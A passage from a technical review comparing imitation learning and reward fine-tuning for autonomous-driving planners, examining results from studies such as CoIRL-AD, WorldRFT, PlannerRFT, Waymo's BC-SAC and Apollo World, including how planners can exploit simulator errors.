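|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned, simple network, one long input list | 5.2 | 45.8 | 32.1 | 8.9 |
| Cloned, simple network, input grouped by object | 11.5 | 39.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| Cloned, transformer | 17.3 | 31.1 | 0.7 | 18.9 |
| CQL, transformer | 54.4 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 53.2 |

Changing the training method mattered far more than changing the network. The CQL planner also reached its goal more often, so it did not avoid collisions merely by driving slowly.

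Part of the gap comes from the cloned transformer's poor driving. In one example it loses its path on a straight road, and in another it drives in circles in dense traffic. It takes the car's current acceleration and yaw rate as inputs and is trained to predict an acceleration and a steering angle, a setup that favors the copycat problem. Diffusion Planner's results on nuPlan showed that imitation can do much better.

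The reward also strongly indicated where to drive. Both planners received ten points from the path the human went on to take, as a stand-in for a route. The reward increased with speed along that route and decreased with distance from it, so it gave the CQL planner an incentive to steer back after drifting, which the imitation loss did not. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better recovery from covariate shift.

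Some of it probably came from anticipating traffic, which the time-to-collision penalty encourages. The discount factor is 0.95 per tenth of a second, so a penalty two seconds away still counts 36 per cent as much as an immediate one. But Guillen-Perez measured only driving outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show how early either planner responds to other cars.

### When fine-tuning on expert driving collapses

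Zheng and colleagues got a much less favourable result with the usual approach of imitation first and rewards afterwards. They started from LAW, a planner that learns by imitation and predicts future features only as an extra training task. They kept the dataset (nuScenes) and the base planner fixed and varied how they combined imitation and rewards. All the results are open-loop.

| Training | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) |
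|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (LAW) | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Rewards only | 6.55 | 4.93 |
| Imitation, then rewards | 4.22 | 4.32 |
| Both losses added together | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| The two losses in alternation | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Two actors, no exchange | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Two actors that compete (CoIRL-AD) | 0.63 | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning broke a working planner in the third row, where collisions rose twentyfold. The larger distance error alone would not show this, because a planner that improved on the human would also have a larger distance error.

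The team attributes the collapse to the problem described earlier, in which a world model trained only on human paths leads the critic to overrate unusual ones. The training logs are consistent with this explanation. Without competition, the critic's average value for predicted futures kept climbing, and the reward-trained actor's paths kept moving further from the imitation actor's. With competition, in which the weaker actor periodically adopts some or all of the stronger one's weights, the value levelled off.

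Besides the driving score, these logs measure only the stability of training. The deployed planner is the imitation actor, which by then has learned from the reinforcement-learning actor, and it receives no forecast.

CoIRL-AD's improvement over LAW is also small enough to be doubtful. The team tried six weights between 0 and 0.005 for the reward-trained actor's weak cloning term. The average error ranged from 0.63 to 0.71 metres and the collision rate from 0.18 to 0.23 per cent, with no clear trend. LAW's results lie inside both ranges, and CoIRL-AD's headline figures come from the best of the six weights. The gain also depended on an unusual design in which each step of the path draws on features of the later steps. Without it, the two competing actors did about as well as LAW, with an average error of 0.64 metres and a collision rate of 0.24 per cent.

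The difference was larger in an unfamiliar city. After training only on the Singapore scenes, LAW had an error of 0.93 metres in Boston and CoIRL-AD had 0.70. The paper's combined score, error multiplied by collision rate, was 0.64 for LAW and 0.15 for CoIRL-AD, which implies collision rates of about 0.7 and 0.2 per cent. This result supports Zheng and colleagues' expectation that rewards help most where demonstrations are sparse. Their test on difficult scenes gives weaker support. On 2,247 scenes where either planner strayed far from the human, the collision rate was 0.34 per cent for LAW and 0.25 per cent for CoIRL-AD, a reduction of about a quarter, compared with about a fifth on the whole test set.

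Zheng and colleagues also tried CQL, which had worked well for Guillen-Perez, but it failed, with an error of 4.67 metres and a collision rate of 3.40 per cent. They attribute the failure to the shortage of bad actions in recordings of competent drivers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Waymo recordings Guillen-Perez used are also human driving. Guillen-Perez supplied the human's future path both as an input and through the reward, which may have prevented the same failure. Even so, that planner's early training runs diverged, and it became stable only after changes to the data filtering, the input scaling and the reward.

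### A collision reward and a short leash

Fine-tuning an imitation-trained planner with rewards can work on nuScenes. *WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a planner of the same family as LAW. Like LAW, the planner predicts future features from its present features and chosen path during training, but it does not use these predictions to plan. The reward is −1 at any point where the path hits another road user and 0 elsewhere. A rule computes the reward from recorded positions, so the method needs neither a critic nor a world model to judge a path.

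The planner samples ten paths, each with six points half a second apart. For path $i$ and point $j$, training normalises the reward within the group and adds up the results from that point onwards:

$$\tilde r_j^{\,i} = \frac{r_j^{\,i} - \text{mean}(r_j)}{\text{std}(r_j)}, \qquad A_j^{\,i} = \sum_{t \ge j} \tilde r_t^{\,i}.$$

The sum is there because the planner outputs each point as a step from the previous one, so an early step shifts every later position. Suppose that in the cut-in example, two of the ten paths hold speed and collide at the sixth point. The mean reward at that point is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the safe paths score +0.5 and the colliding ones −2. The sum adds each path's score to its first six steps, so the planner learns to slow down from the first half-second, although the collision happens three seconds in.

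If no sampled path collides, all the rewards are equal and the planner learns nothing from the scene. This keeps routine frames from dominating the training, but it also means that the reward never penalises caution. When the neighbouring car stays in its lane, holding speed and slowing down both earn 0. A planner that cannot tell these scenes from ones where the car leaves its lane would learn to slow down every time, without using a forecast.

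A set of terms limits that tendency by keeping the planner close to its imitation-trained version. One penalises the difference between the two versions' path distributions, and another penalises the distance between their average paths. The learning rate was also about one seventeenth of the rate used for imitation.

On nuScenes, the average error barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48 metres, while the collision rate fell from 0.15 to 0.05 per cent. As a control, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the planner on the same safety loss by supervised learning. This lowered the collision rate to 0.10 per cent, half of the reduction achieved with reinforcement learning.

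The test set has roughly 4,800 samples, so a difference of 0.05 percentage points is two or three samples. Changing other settings moved the rate by as much. Groups of five paths gave 0.08 per cent and groups of fifteen gave 0.07, and every combination of path length and spacing other than the chosen one gave between 0.09 and 0.12. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the data can't establish its size.

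Yang and colleagues also show attention maps in which their planner's attention is concentrated on nearby vehicles that receive little attention in LAW. But the maps compare two planners with different designs, not one planner before and after reward fine-tuning, so the difference could as easily come from the new image features.

### Which parts of the score improve

NAVSIM results are more informative, because the test set is larger and the score has separate parts. If rewards made a planner respond better to predicted traffic, the parts for collisions and time to collision should improve. DriveWLA, the planner that combines a video model with a vision-language model, gained 1.5 points from reward fine-tuning. The planner in *WorldRFT* gained less. The third planner in the table is Epona, which predicts future video and the ego path from shared features. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026)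 fine-tuned it on rewards alone in *SimVTA*, as one stage of a larger experiment.

| Planner and training | PDMS | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Staying on the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldRFT, imitation | 87.0 | 97.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 80.9 |
| WorldRFT, with rewards | 87.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 96.8 | 81.7 |
| DriveWLA, imitation | 90.8 | 99.2 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 84.0 |
| DriveWLA, rewards on the total score | 92.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
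| DriveWLA, rewards on each part | 92.3 | 99.1 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 86.4 |
| Epona, imitation | 86.2 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 95.0 | 80.3 |
| Epona, with rewards | 89.1 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 83.6 |

All three planners improved mainly by leaving the road less often and making more progress. A planner can do both without forecasting other road users, although predicting a gap in traffic may also let it drive faster. In DriveWLA, the two parts of the score that concern other road users fell slightly. The planner stayed on the road in about 120 more of the 12,146 test scenes, which alone adds about 0.9 points to its score.

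*WorldRFT* gained 0.8 points, the same as DAP. Its reward covers only collisions, yet the largest changes were in road-keeping and progress. The ten extra rounds of training may have contributed, and the NAVSIM experiment has no control that trained for equally long without rewards.

Epona is the only planner whose time-to-collision score rose clearly, by 2.1 points, but its collision score fell by 0.7 points, equivalent to about 85 scenes. Epona probably made so much more progress because its reward gave progress a weight of 10 out of 17, compared with 5 out of 12 in PDMS. The overall gain is not due to chance, since Jing and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and got scores of 89.0, 89.1 and 89.2.

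DriveWLA's two reward schemes differ in how they compare sampled paths. In the simpler one, each path's advantage comes from its total score. In the other, Wang and colleagues normalise every part of the score separately within the group, add the results with weights, and rescale the sum. They then multiply it by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the total score within the group and $\tau$ is a constant. The factor shrinks updates from groups whose paths all score about the same.

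This addresses the weakness of normalised GRPO described earlier, in which four small differences in routine scenes outweighed one large difference in a cut-in. For those same groups, with scores from 0 to 1, the factor is 0.96 in the cut-in scene and 0.15 in each of the others if $\tau$ is 0.1. The four routine scenes then push towards holding speed with a combined weight of 0.59, and the cut-in pushes towards easing off with 0.96. A planner that cannot tell the scenes apart would therefore learn to ease off, which is the safer habit. But because general caution is again rewarded overall, the planner has less incentive to learn to distinguish them. In practice the change added 0.2 points, which for some planners is too little to separate from the variation between training runs.

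Reward fine-tuning trained only a small set of weights added to the path-generating part of DriveWLA. The team did not repeat its tests of the predicted features afterwards.

### Futures that the recording lacks

Jing and colleagues argue that because a recording contains only one future, reward fine-tuning scores the planner's new paths but never shows it what the car would see along them. Training the video prediction on the recorded future would pair a new path with video of a different one.

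SimVTA supplies the missing video by rendering it from scenes rebuilt from real recordings. The scenes are rebuilt with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. For each situation, Epona samples 32 paths, and a rule scores them. The simulator renders video for up to four of the best paths that pass a set of safety checks. The model then trains on the videos it predicts least well, and is also trained with GRPO on the path scores. When driving, it outputs a path without generating any video.

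| Fine-tuning of Epona | PDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 86.2 |
| Rewards only | 89.1 |
| Rewards and rendered video, updating only the video part | 89.1 |
| Rewards and rendered video, also updating the shared features | 91.3 |
| The same, with videos rendered once in advance | 90.4 |
| The same, with videos swapped between paths | 83.1 |

The video helped only when it could change the features that the planner shares with the video part. So the extra 2.2 points, like the gains from other training-only forecasts, came from better features. Doubling the number of rendered videos did not increase the gain.

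Swapping the videos between paths in the same scene lowered the score by 8.2 points and left the planner worse than before fine-tuning. Training on mismatched pairs of path and video therefore damages the shared features. The result is not evidence of strong coupling between the plan and the forecast, because the swap took place during training and the planner does not use a forecast when it drives.

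The table lacks a useful control in which the video part keeps training on recorded futures for the paths that humans actually drove. Those pairings are correct and need no simulator. Without this control, the 2.2 points could come from the new futures or from continuing to train on video while the rewards change everything else. The second explanation is plausible because fine-tuning on rewards alone may harm a model's forecasts. On a standard measure of video quality, where lower is better, the rewards-only version scored 105.4 and SimVTA scored 46.3. The comparison leaves out the original model, so it is unclear how much of that gap the rewards caused.

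Rendering shows the model the view from a new path, but not how other drivers would have reacted to it. Jing and colleagues leave reactive traffic to future work. Their best version also renders only safe paths, so the model does not see the consequences of a bad decision. Two variants that also rendered low-scoring paths scored 90.9, slightly less than the version without them, but these variants also changed how training treats unsafe paths.

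### Drift and the ceiling set by imitation

*PaIR-Drive* (2026) objects to training with imitation first and rewards second. It argues that the planner drifts away from the good behaviour it learned from humans, and that the imitation policy limits how good the planner can become. CoIRL-AD's third row, imitation followed by rewards, is the clearest support for the first claim.

WorldRFT, DriveWLA and SimVTA all fine-tuned their planners after imitation training without a collapse. All three score paths with a rule instead of a learned critic, and they keep the planner close to its imitation-trained version. The collapse in CoIRL-AD's experiment therefore looks like a failure of the critic, probably made worse by too weak a constraint on the planner, rather than an unavoidable result of fine-tuning on expert recordings. CoIRL-AD's reward falls as the planner's actions depart from the human's,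 so the reward alone should have discouraged a four-metre drift.

The second complaint is harder to answer because the strong constraint that prevents drift makes the problem worse by limiting the variety of the sampled paths. CoIRL-AD explores an especially narrow range of paths. It varies one step at a time and keeps the others at their most likely values, because varying all the steps independently would produce a zigzag.

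CoIRL-AD and DAP keep the planner close to the recorded human action. The other three keep it close to its own earlier version, which leaves less room for new responses to the forecast. SimVTA's constraint is looser than the others in one respect. Its old path generator takes the current shared features as input, so its paths change as those features improve.

Epona gained 2.9 points from rewards alone, so planners can clearly improve beyond what imitation achieves. SimVTA's further 2.2 points suggest that the features partly limit performance and that the planner can improve them while staying close to human driving.

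RAPiD, the planner by Reddy and colleagues, instead loosens the limit on the data by mixing human paths with paths from an existing diffusion planner. Its critic learns by implicit Q-learning, which estimates values using only the actions in the data. The critic then helps to train a faster copy of the diffusion planner. During driving, the copy proposes several paths and the critic picks one. In ablations, the benefit came from the critic's ranking, since choosing among the candidates at random did not help.

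The copy can choose only among paths it proposes, and it learned to propose paths like the original's. Its results fit the criticism in *PaIR-Drive* fairly well. It roughly matched the original in replayed traffic on nuPlan and was competitive in reactive traffic. Its main improvement was a drop in computing time from 101 to 18 milliseconds. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rewards, because the copy differs from the original in more than its training signal.

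### Agreement between stated reasoning and action

A study of written reasoning, *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a before-and-after measure of consistency inside one model. It fine-tuned a vision-language model to choose a manoeuvre, such as "go straight and decelerate", rather than output a path. In complex scenes, the model first fills in a fixed form covering the conditions, critical objects, free lanes and its intention, then states the action.

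A set of rules checks whether the action fits the form. If the form lists an obstacle on the ego path, the action must be to slow down or stop. If it lists a vehicle cutting in close ahead, the model may not accelerate. Braking also breaks a rule if the form lists no reason for it. The consistency score is the share of 428 complex test scenes in which the model breaks none of the rules. The table compares it with the share of all 574 test scenes in which the chosen action was correct.

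| Training | Consistent (%) | Correct action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None for driving | 72.20 | 17.77 |
| Supervised | 62.15 | 70.73 |
| Supervised, then GRPO without the consistency reward | 71.50 | 75.61 |
| Supervised, then GRPO with it | 96.96 | 79.27 |
| The same, plus a reward for prudence | 97.20 | 80.14 |

The rise from 62.15 to 97.20 per cent is an increase from 266 to 416 scenes. Supervised training had first lowered the score by ten points while making the actions far more accurate, and the same happened with a second base model. This pattern resembles what Ye and colleagues claim about imitation and the scene forecast.

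Most of the later rise came because GRPO rewarded the model using the same rules that calculate the test score, though on different scenes. Rewarding only a correct action and format raised consistency only to 71.50. The rules are a fair measure of consistency, since they agreed with human reviewers on 96.2 per cent of 585 generated answers. On six sets of unusual scenes from other sources, the finished model averaged 85.18 per cent, and its lowest score was 78.84, where it had to interpret traffic signs. The team did not run the supervised model on those scenes, so the size of the gain there is unknown.

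Even when the form and the action are consistent, the action also may not depend on the form. The model could choose the action from the image and then write a form to match. The larger model that produced the training examples worked in that order, picking an action first and writing its reasons afterwards. However, the lists of objects became more accurate during fine-tuning, with their F1 score rising from 78.62 to 88.46 per cent, which would be unlikely if the model had only learned to write forms that justify its actions.

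Separating these explanations would require editing the form while keeping the image the same, for example by adding a pedestrian on the ego path, and checking whether the action changes. When Chembu and colleagues tried something similar in a single scene, one driving model's path didn't change.

Even a positive result would provide little evidence about forecasts, because the form describes the scene as it is now. Its closest entry to a prediction is the one for a vehicle that is cutting in. The form does not record where that vehicle will be in three seconds, which the planner needs to decide how hard to brake.

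## Reward fine-tuning in simulators

In a simulator, the planner's own plans determine its next inputs, so it can practise returning to its lane after drifting out, or learn from a crash after braking too late. This directly addresses covariate shift, which can make imitation errors grow with the square of a drive's length. It is less clear whether simulator training makes the plan depend more on the forecast. The studies below measured driving scores and crash rates, but none replaced the forecast before and after fine-tuning to see how much the plan changed.

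### Rewards where crashes are likely

An influential early study came from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a planner on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The planner $\pi$ drove through these segments in a simulator while the other road users replayed their recorded movements. Training maximised

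$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\text{data}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The first part is soft actor-critic, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the planner's choices, and the second is behaviour cloning with weight $\lambda$. Both parts guide the planner in situations like those in the recordings, but it has to rely mainly on the rewards when its own driving takes it into different situations.

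Waymo calls this method BC-SAC. It is almost certainly the source of the SAC-BC that Ye and colleagues cite for DAP, since they describe SAC-BC as behaviour cloning augmented with soft actor-critic updates. But DAP's version learns only from fixed recordings, so its critic needs a conservative penalty, whereas Waymo's planner can try unfamiliar actions in simulation and learn from the results. Because of this difference, Waymo's results are weak support for DAP's fine-tuning.

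The reward covers only safety. The planner loses points when it comes within one metre of another vehicle or the road edge, in proportion to how far inside that metre it is. For example, it loses 0.6 points at every step in which it is 0.4 metres from a car. It has to learn everything else, including moving forward, through imitation.

Lu and colleagues grouped the test segments by risk, using a classifier that estimated how likely an existing Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss on each one. The table gives the percentage of segments in which each planner, trained on the riskiest tenth of the data, hit something or left the road. Progress is the distance covered on the unselected segments as a percentage of the human's.

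| Planner | Riskiest 1% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% | Unselected | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| Imitation in the simulator (MGAIL) | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Rewards only (SAC) | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Imitation and rewards (BC-SAC) | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

On the riskiest segments, BC-SAC failed less than half as often as behaviour cloning. Its advantage shrank on easier segments, and on the unselected segments MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, although that gap is about as large as the spread between training runs. The redundancy argument predicts this pattern, since imitation does well on the ordinary driving that makes up most of the recordings.

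Some of the extra safety may come from driving shorter distances. BC-SAC covered 12 per cent less distance than the human drivers, while behaviour cloning covered 2 per cent less. In a further experiment, a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

Changing the training data also reduced failures, without any rewards. Behaviour cloning on all the segments failed on 9.74 per cent of the riskiest ones. Training on only the riskiest tenth cut that to 5.79 per cent, a 41 per cent reduction.

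The study provides little evidence about coupling, because the planner receives the current state of the traffic, not a scene forecast. The planner also has only a weak incentive to act early, because rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.92 per step. If the simulator runs at the recordings' rate of 15 steps a second, a collision three seconds ahead counts about 2 per cent as much as an immediate one.

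### Larger gains in traffic that reacts

*PlannerRFT* starts from Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation to generate the ego path and the paths of surrounding vehicles together. Diffusion planners are hard to fine-tune with GRPO because GRPO learns by comparing sampled paths, and theirs tend to be nearly identical. To vary the samples, *PlannerRFT* uses a frozen copy of the planner to propose a reference path, then steers each sample up to 2.5 metres to either side of it and up to 25 per cent faster or slower. A small additional network learns which of these variations suit the scene.

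At each simulated step, the planner generates eight such paths. A rule similar to PDMS scores each path over four seconds, and the GRPO update uses these scores. The simulator then executes the first action of a randomly chosen path, and the planner plans again from the new position. The frozen copy and the extra network are used only during training.

The scoring rule also lets the planner learn from groups in which every path crashes. If one path collides after two seconds and another after three, PDMS gives both 0 and the planner learns nothing from them. *PlannerRFT* instead adds up the reward for the steps before the crash, so with a reward of 1 per step and a four-second horizon, the paths score 0.5 and 0.75. When another car cuts in, the planner could therefore learn to brake a little earlier even if it has not yet sampled a path that avoids the crash.

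The table compares closed-loop nuPlan scores before and after fine-tuning, using the same sampling procedure for both planners.

| Test set | Traffic | Imitation | With rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Replayed | 89.81 | 89.96 | +0.15 |
| Val14 | Reactive | 82.94 | 84.46 | +1.52 |
| Test14-random | Replayed | 89.14 | 90.76 | +1.62 |
| Test14-random | Reactive | 82.63 | 85.80 | +3.17 |
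| Test14-hard | Replayed | 76.01 | 77.16 | +1.15 |
| Test14-hard | Reactive | 68.18 | 72.21 | +4.03 |

*PlannerRFT* also fine-tuned the planner by imitation on the same 24,691 scenes, those in which it had originally scored below 90, a control that DAP's ablation lacks. The planner's scores fell on Val14 and Test14-hard in both kinds of traffic, so extra training on difficult scenes does not explain the gains from reward fine-tuning.

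The gains are larger in reactive traffic. The planner never met reacting cars in training, because *PlannerRFT*'s simulator replays recorded traffic. It therefore can't have learned the habits of the test traffic, and must have learned something more general, such as keeping safer gaps. Better interaction with other road users would explain this pattern, but so might two other things:

- The planner had more room to improve in reactive traffic, because it started from a lower score. This accounts for much of the difference on Test14-random, where fine-tuning removed 18 per cent of the shortfall from 100 in reactive traffic and 15 per cent in replayed traffic. On Test14-hard the figures were 13 and 5 per cent, so starting lower is not the whole explanation there.
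- Replayed cars cannot make way for a sound lane change that the human didn't make, so the score in replayed traffic may not show the improvement.

The component scores support the idea that the planner interacts better with other traffic. On Test14-hard in reactive traffic, the time-to-collision score rose from 79.1 to 84.9 and the collision-avoidance score from 86.6 to 89.0, while progress stayed at about 77. Planners fine-tuned on recordings, by contrast, improved mostly by staying on the road and making more progress. Scores on this set move in steps of about 0.37 points, which implies about 270 scenarios, so the time-to-collision gain amounts to about 16 of them. Shortening the reward horizon from four seconds to two lowered the score by 2.1 points in reactive traffic and by 0.7 in replayed traffic, as expected if the planner has to look further ahead when interacting.

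These results do not show that the plan follows the forecast more closely, because the other cars' current positions and speeds may be enough for keeping safer gaps. An experimenter could test this directly with Diffusion Planner by fixing the surrounding cars' predicted paths at altered values while the model generates the ego path.

The paper lists "plan-motion alignment", meaning agreement between the planned path and the path the vehicle actually drives, among the reasons for its gains. An imitation-trained planner ignores the vehicle's controller, so it may plan a tight manoeuvre that the controller cannot follow. Executing the plans in a simulator exposes such errors without involving the forecast.

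Longer imitation training can help as much as reward fine-tuning when the starting planner is weak. In the supplement to *PlannerRFT*, a planner trained by imitation for 100 epochs scored 59.5 on Test14-hard in reactive traffic, and reward fine-tuning raised that to 67.5. Imitation training for 500 epochs reached 68.2 without rewards. The rule-based PDM-Closed still leads on that test with 75.2.

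### Practice or rewards

Fine-tuning in a simulator exposes the planner to the results of its own actions and also gives it rewards. A few experiments separate the effects of these two changes.

*Apollo World* (2026), from Baidu's World Model Team, describes a simulator for the company's robotaxis that includes a model of how the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians behave. The model controls these road users rather than the ego vehicle, but the team trained it much as others train planners. It first learned to copy recorded motion, then to predict from its own earlier outputs, with the recorded motion still as the target. Finally, the team fine-tuned it with penalties for collisions, small gaps, crossing hard boundaries, straying from the recording and driving too slowly.

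| Measure | Imitation | Practice, still imitating | Practice with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error (m) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Collisions with any road user (%) | 1.60 | 1.51 | 0.60 |
| Collisions with the ego vehicle (%) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Reached the goal (%) | 77.3 | 81.4 | 83.4 |

The practice stage lowered the path error and helped the simulated road users reach their goals, but it barely reduced collisions. Reward fine-tuning, the last stage, cut collisions with the ego vehicle by more than three quarters but undid most of the improvement in path error. Judged by path error alone, the model would have seemed worse after this stage.

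The reward stage started from the model that had practised, so the experiment doesn't show what rewards would do without practice. The model also controls all the other road users, which makes avoiding collisions easier than it is for a planner that controls only the ego vehicle, because the others may act unpredictably.

Practice in the simulator played a larger role in Waymo's results. On the riskiest segments, MGAIL, which imitates in the simulator, failed 1.6 percentage points less often than behaviour cloning, and adding rewards lowered the failure rate by another 1.6 points. MGAIL trains the planner to produce whole drives that resemble human ones, which may teach it more than matching a recorded path step by step. The planners also represent actions differently, so the equal gains from practice and rewards are only a rough guide to how much each contributes.

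*RAD*, by Gao and colleagues, suggests the opposite. The team used 3D Gaussian splatting, the technique behind SimVTA's rendered videos, to rebuild 4,305 clips of risky, dense traffic from real recordings. They trained a camera-based planner in 3,968 of these scenes and tested it in the other 337. The planner collided in about 77 of the test scenes after imitation alone and in about 30 after the best mix of imitation and rewards. When the team removed only the reward for avoiding moving road users, it collided in about 80, so training with the remaining rewards did not reduce collisions compared with imitation alone.

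Almost all of the improvement was in collisions with moving road users, which fell from about 71 scenes to 27, while collisions with static objects fell from 6 to 3. This suggests that rewards improved the planner's response to traffic, but general caution could also account for much of the improvement. Besides the ordinary reward, the training uses extra terms, including one that shifts probability towards harder braking whenever the planner hits something ahead. Without these terms, the planner collided in about 84 scenes, more than after imitation alone. The benchmark doesn't measure progress, and it measures deviation from the nearest point on the human's path, so driving more slowly would not worsen a planner's score.

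*RAD* would also suit a test of coupling. Its planner uses features that the network learned by predicting the future paths of other road users, and these features stay frozen during reward training. An experimenter could swap them with features from another scene, once before reward training and once after. Any difference in the plan's response between the two swaps would come from the training of the planning part and its separate image encoder.

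### Claims about causal confusion

Gao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning cures causal confusion because a planner in a simulator learns the consequences of its actions, so one that merely continues its past motion will crash and lose reward. The argument is reasonable, but the paper tests it only through driving results. It does not, for instance, alter the planner's speed reading or remove an irrelevant object to see which inputs the plan depends on. *PlannerRFT* makes the same claim and supports it with a single example scene.

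*CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more specific test, training one planner design both by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Randomly hiding the ego vehicle's past positions and current speed during training, a common remedy for copycat behaviour, raised the imitation-trained planner's closed-loop score on nuPlan from 91.5 to 92.7 but lowered the reward-trained planner's from 94.1 to 89.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning deals with causal confusion by itself, which makes the remedy unnecessary.

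Their own results suggest another explanation. Hiding the ego vehicle's motion also disrupted the critic, which needs the vehicle's speed to predict future rewards, and the training loss more than tripled. This could hurt a planner's performance whether or not the planner relied too heavily on its past motion.

*CarPlanner* is more informative about the forecast. It first predicts the future paths of all other road users, then builds the ego path one pose at a time, with the forecast as an explicit input at every step. A rule also uses the forecast to check the candidate paths for safety before the vehicle drives. During training, the same fixed predictions replace a simulator. The versions trained with and without rewards both use the forecast in these ways, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of rewards on a planner with an explicit forecast.

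With the best settings for each, imitation scored 93.4 and reinforcement learning 94.1. The test has 261 scenarios, so raising fewer than two of them from zero to a perfect score would produce a difference that large. The rewards also would not have taught much anticipation. With a discount factor of 0.1, a collision two steps ahead counts 1 per cent as much as an immediate one, and most of the guidance comes from a reward for staying close to the human's path.

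### A test by another team

Planners usually get their best results from the team that designed them, but *WorldOcc* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several planners designed by other teams. Its simulator represents the surroundings as a three-dimensional grid of labelled cells. One of the planners was adapted from World Engine, a method for fine-tuning a planner with rewards. It scores a fixed list of 4,096 candidate paths. Feng and colleagues trained it by imitation, then fine-tuned the scoring part with World Engine's procedure.

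The benchmark's score, from 0 to 1, is driving quality multiplied by the share of the route completed. The benchmark uses three kinds of traffic: replayed recordings, cars trained to imitate recorded drivers, and cars trained to crash into the ego vehicle.

| Traffic | Imitation | With rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 0.273 | 0.293 |
| Imitating human drivers | 0.268 | 0.287 |
| Trying to collide | 0.247 | 0.263 |

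The gain was about 0.02 in all three and, unlike in *PlannerRFT*, did not grow in more demanding traffic. It came mostly from staying on the road, which rose from 0.874 to 0.970, and from comfort, which rose from 0.791 to 0.960. Collision avoidance rose less, from 0.941 to 0.976. Neither version completed more than a third of the route on average, whereas following the human's path completed 94 per cent, so most of the potential benefit of better driving was not achieved.

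The hostile traffic is also a doubtful test of whether a planner responds to other road users. A network that takes only ego motion as input fell from 0.244 in replayed traffic to 0.065 in hostile traffic, but a planner that always drives straight ahead, and so also ignores other road users, fell only from 0.227 to 0.221. Because the team fine-tuned and scored World Engine's planner in the same simulator, some of the gain may reflect adaptation to that simulator.

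All the planners in this section drove in simulation, so their results do not show how reward fine-tuning affects a car on a public road. *Apollo World* comes closer by testing the software that drives Baidu's robotaxis, but it also used a simulator, and it varied the traffic's behaviour while keeping the driving software the same.

### What simulation adds, and what it costs

In a simulator, unlike in training on recordings, small errors accumulate, and a crash counts against the earlier decisions that led to it. This explains why closed-loop training can improve a planner that already matches human paths well. The simulator also exposes the planner to interactions that recordings seldom contain, such as a half-finished lane change with a car closing in from behind. In one of *PlannerRFT*'s examples, the imitation-trained planner got stuck between two lanes and crashed. After 10 million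 steps of fine-tuning it stayed in its lane, and after 25 million it completed the lane change.

Reward fine-tuning in simulators takes substantial computation and engineering. *PlannerRFT* fine-tuned for 40 million simulated steps on eight high-end graphics processors. At ten steps a second, that is about 1,100 hours of driving, close to the size of the whole nuPlan dataset. The work required building a simulator ten times faster than nuPlan's own, which replayed recorded traffic because reactive cars slowed training. *PlannerRFT* also worked only with object lists and maps. Training from camera images requires rendering, for which Gao and colleagues built a separate reconstruction of every clip.

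*CarPlanner* avoided most of this computation by using its own forecast as the simulator, and trained on two consumer graphics processors. However, the planner then learns in a simulated world that contains the forecast's errors.

### Errors that a planner can exploit

A planner trained on rewards learns whatever earns them in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

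Replayed traffic is the most common source of such errors. Suppose a car cuts in 15 metres ahead and the ego vehicle brakes from 15 to 10 metres per second over two seconds. In the recording, the human driving the ego vehicle changed lanes instead, so the replayed car ten metres behind continues at 15 metres per second and hits the ego vehicle after three seconds. A real driver would have braked, but the planner learns that slowing down for a cut-in is dangerous. In *RAD*, the extra training term encourages the planner to accelerate when a car hits it from behind.

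Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures each for BC-SAC and MGAIL. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed road user ran into the ego vehicle because the ego vehicle had departed from the recorded drive. BC-SAC had fewer scrapes and road departures, so the rewards had partly replaced the planner's own mistakes with collisions that reacting traffic might have prevented.

*Apollo World* reports that Baidu's driving software got through 92.3 per cent of ordinary test scenes without a collision in replayed traffic, and 98.9 per cent with simulated road users that react. Of the collisions in replayed traffic, 87 per cent disappeared when the road users could react.

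Reactive traffic can be wrong in the opposite direction. If simulated drivers always give way, a planner can earn rewards by forcing its way into gaps that real drivers would close. Baidu's model was itself fine-tuned to avoid collisions, so it may be more accommodating than real traffic. The team can also adjust how aggressive the model is, which changed the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle from 2.1 to 15.6 per cent in a set of scenes with dense interactions. A planner trained only against the gentlest setting could learn habits that fail against the most aggressive one.

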